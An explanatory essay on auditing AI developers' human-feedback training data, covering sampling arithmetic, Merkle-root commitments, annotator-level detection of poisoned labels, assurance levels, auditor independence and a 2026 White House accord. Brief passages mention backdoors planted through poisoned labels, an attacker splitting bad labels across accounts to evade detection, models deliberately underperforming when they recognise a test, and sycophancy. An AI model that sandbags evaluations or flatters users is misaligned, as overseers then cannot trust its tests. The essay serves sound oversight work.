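If a sample of 299 records contains no bad ones, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the records are bad, but not that none are. If the sample contains one bad record, it no longer supports that claim. An auditor who wants to allow for one bad record must plan to sample 473 records from the start, because enlarging the sample only after finding a bad record makes the test easier to pass.

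The auditor must also choose the records, because a folder of "representative" examples from the developer is useless for this arithmetic. Once the developer has committed to a Merkle root, the auditor draws record numbers at random and the developer returns each record with its 576-byte proof. The developer can't substitute a cleaner record for an embarrassing one, and the proofs for 4,000 records take up only 2.3 megabytes.

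If the developer fails to produce a record but a dated entry shows that an annotator had asked for erasure, the auditor can draw another record and report the gap. Without such an entry, the missing record should count as bad. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite ISA 705, an international standard for financial audits, under which auditors who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

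### What the annotators' numbers add

Suppose 200 of the vendor's 120,000 labels are bad, and all 200 came from annotator 217, who judged 300 pairs. The auditor checks ten labels from each of the 400 annotators, or 4,000 in total. Two-thirds of annotator 217's labels are bad, so the auditor should find about seven bad labels among that annotator's ten.

If the records leave out annotators' ID numbers, the auditor sees only seven bad labels in 4,000. That is 0.175%, which looks like ordinary noise and is well below the 1% limit, so the vendor passes. The ID numbers show that all seven came from one person, who made ten of the sampled labels. If all annotators made bad labels at the same low rate, an auditor would find even three among any one person's ten in fewer than one audit in 4,000. The auditor can then pull that person's other 290 labels and find the rest of the bad ones.

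In practice, even careful people disagree about labels. If two careful people disagree on a quarter of all pairs, reviewers will dispute about 1,000 of the 4,000 labels. Annotator 217 will have added only about five of those disputes, too few to notice in the total. Even if the auditor counts disputes by annotator, one or two honest annotators are likely to have seven or more disputed labels out of ten by chance. The auditor should therefore check another 50 labels from each annotator who stands out. Of those 50, reviewers would dispute 12 or 13 of an honest annotator's labels and about 37 of annotator 217's.

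The reviewers shouldn't see the original label until they have made their own choice. They also need the version of the instructions that the original labeller used, since a reviewer working from version 2 would reject many labels made honestly under version 1. At four minutes each, 4,000 judgements take about 267 hours.

This method depends on bad labels clustering in a few accounts. An attacker with 20 accounts could submit ten bad labels from each, and the auditor would again find about seven, but mostly from different accounts. The vendor's identity checks therefore matter as much as the numbers in the file, because they make it harder for one person to open 20 accounts.

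### Interviews and the report

The auditor should choose the annotators to interview at random and ask the vendor to pass on the invitations, because a vendor that chose the interviewees would probably choose satisfied ones. Useful questions include which instructions the annotators saw, how fast they had to work and what happened when a reviewer rejected a judgement. If the documentation lists version 2 of the instructions but half the interviewees never saw it, the documentation is wrong even if every signature is valid.

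Few people will admit to using a chatbot if they could lose their job for it, so the auditor can ask each interviewee to redo 20 of their old comparisons under supervision. If careful annotators repeat their earlier choice 85% of the time, they will match about 17 of the 20, while someone who originally clicked at random will match about ten. This test won't detect a person whose chatbot made sensible choices, although a big difference between their supervised and originally recorded working times would be suspicious.

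The report should give the sample size, the definition of a bad label, every failure and anything the auditor asked for but did not get. It should print the dataset's root, so that readers can tell exactly which data the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a developer receives new comparisons every week, the conclusions could lapse within days. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for the public. The developer may correct factual errors but should have no control over the conclusions.

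### Four levels of assurance

No leading developer is known to have opened its feedback pipeline to an audit like this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit of an entire company. The costs below are their rough estimates. The dates, which they gave in January 2026, assumed that investment would arrive soon.

| Level | Access relevant to feedback data | Rough cost | Feasible |
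|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written statements about training, and interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Subsets of the training data, samples of training logs and wider interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All the training data, and logs with cryptographic provenance | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
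| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company, and several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have to accept the developer's word about its comparisons. An AAL-2 auditor could sample and re-judge labels, but would have to assume that the samples were representative and that the developer wasn't being deceptive. If the developer committed to a Merkle root of its records and the auditor then drew record numbers at random, the auditor would have much less need to assume that the samples were representative. This would take almost no extra work.

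Even AAL-3 might miss the 2,100 undeclared comparisons. It relies on tracking computing power to reveal hidden training runs above an agreed size, but these comparisons would lengthen a short run by only about 1%. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch small-scale deception.

A feedback pipeline is much smaller than a company, though, so a developer could give auditors AAL-3 access to its 200,000 comparisons long before it was ready to give them the same access to its pretraining data, weights and data centres.

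### Who pays the auditor

Developers and charitable donors pay for most outside assessments of AI today. An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract, or early access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that competition for clients led to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Brundage and colleagues would like to borrow several safeguards from financial auditing. Financial auditors may not advise a company on systems they will later audit, and must wait before moving between an audit firm and its client. Having the lead auditor personally sign the findings has also been shown to improve results. Another common rule limits how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, exceeding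 either limit. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues would let them help audit a company whose shares they hold if they disclose the holding, but not lead the audit.

Companies that certify their own products may put pressure on the employees who do the certifying. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure from management. A labelling vendor's own quality reviewers are in a similar position, because the vendor loses money when they reject a batch.

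Insurers could pay for audits instead, or a regulator could collect a levy and assign the auditors. Insurers are promising customers because they would want an accurate account of the risk. There is little evidence on these funding models, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one, but for AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

A government auditor isn't automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

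### The White House accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They are the signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

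Training data are not an explicit part of the auditors' job. In the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An auditor could reasonably argue that this covers the comparisons that teach a model to refuse to help with a bioweapon, but it would be harder to argue that it covers those that make a model flatter its users.

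Under this wording, auditors also test the developer's procedures rather than the data. If the procedure is to check 1% of each delivery, the auditor can confirm that someone checked 1,200 of the vendor's 120,000 comparisons, but if there is no such procedure, the auditor has nothing to test. Feedback data will therefore be in scope mainly where a developer chooses to include them.

The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, a month after they are due to hire the auditors who will assess them. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Voluntary access can also change quickly. Martino Lena describes how Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, then committed days later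 to embedding outside evaluators.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Both pieces are by people in the audit business, who would gain from such rules, but the concern is realistic because a firm that skipped the re-judging could bid for 267 fewer hours of work.

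### Secrets, privacy and cost

An auditor can do almost all of this work without taking any data away. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where a small team examines confidential files and takes out only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI, with company-issued devices, confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks. Software can also protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that runs evaluations inside secure hardware, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

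Every reviewer needs the annotators' instructions, but only the lead auditor needs the weights of the reward signals. Showing the weights only to the lead auditor would address much of the trade secret objection, but would not help if the vendor's contract forbids showing the data to anyone.

Annotators' privacy is fairly easy to protect, because the sampling needs only their pseudonyms and the vendor can arrange the interviews. Users' privacy is harder to protect, because an auditor has to read private conversations to check their votes. The developer could sample only users who agreed to human review, but an attacker could then avoid scrutiny by refusing.

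Re-judging 4,000 labels would cost $4,000 at the vendor's rate, or perhaps $27,000 with specialists at $100 an hour. Both are small compared with the $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, which covers far more than feedback. But a small developer that spent $120,000 on comparisons would pay over eight times as much for an AAL-2 audit as it did for the data. Desai warns that smaller firms will go without audits that are too expensive. These firms could start with the count, the signature checks and a sample of 299.

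### Whether to audit the model instead

Some people would spend the whole budget on testing the finished model, because its behaviour is what helps or harms people. Testing that behaviour also covers every possible cause, including pretraining text that a feedback audit would not examine. Testers can often work through an ordinary interface, without seeing trade secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment already consists of such tests, with an emphasis on dangerous capabilities and deception.

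A simple test of OLMo 3's behaviour exposed its sycophancy, but an auditor who checked the hashes, signatures and individual labels would have passed the dataset.

But the test could not show the cause, which Blank and colleagues traced through the record of which model wrote each answer. A developer with only the test result could train the model on similar questions until it passed, but the underlying tendency might remain. Tests also find only what someone thinks to test for, and the tests of GPT-4o did not cover sycophancy. The auditor who notices annotator 217's labels can find a backdoor without guessing its secret phrase, as a tester would have to. Some models may also recognise a test and deliberately perform worse, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to investigate this from AAL-2 upwards.

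On balance, auditors should test the model before sampling the labels. Testing is cheaper and measures the harm directly, and auditors can use a bad result to decide which comparisons to examine. The exception is safety data, where poisoning may not change any ordinary test result, so a developer should have those labels sampled even if the model passes.

The developer needs to keep records before any bad result appears, because an auditor may be unable to recover a detail that nobody recorded at the time. Keeping them takes little effort while the annotators are working, and the developer can put off the labor-intensive part of the audit until a test suggests a problem.
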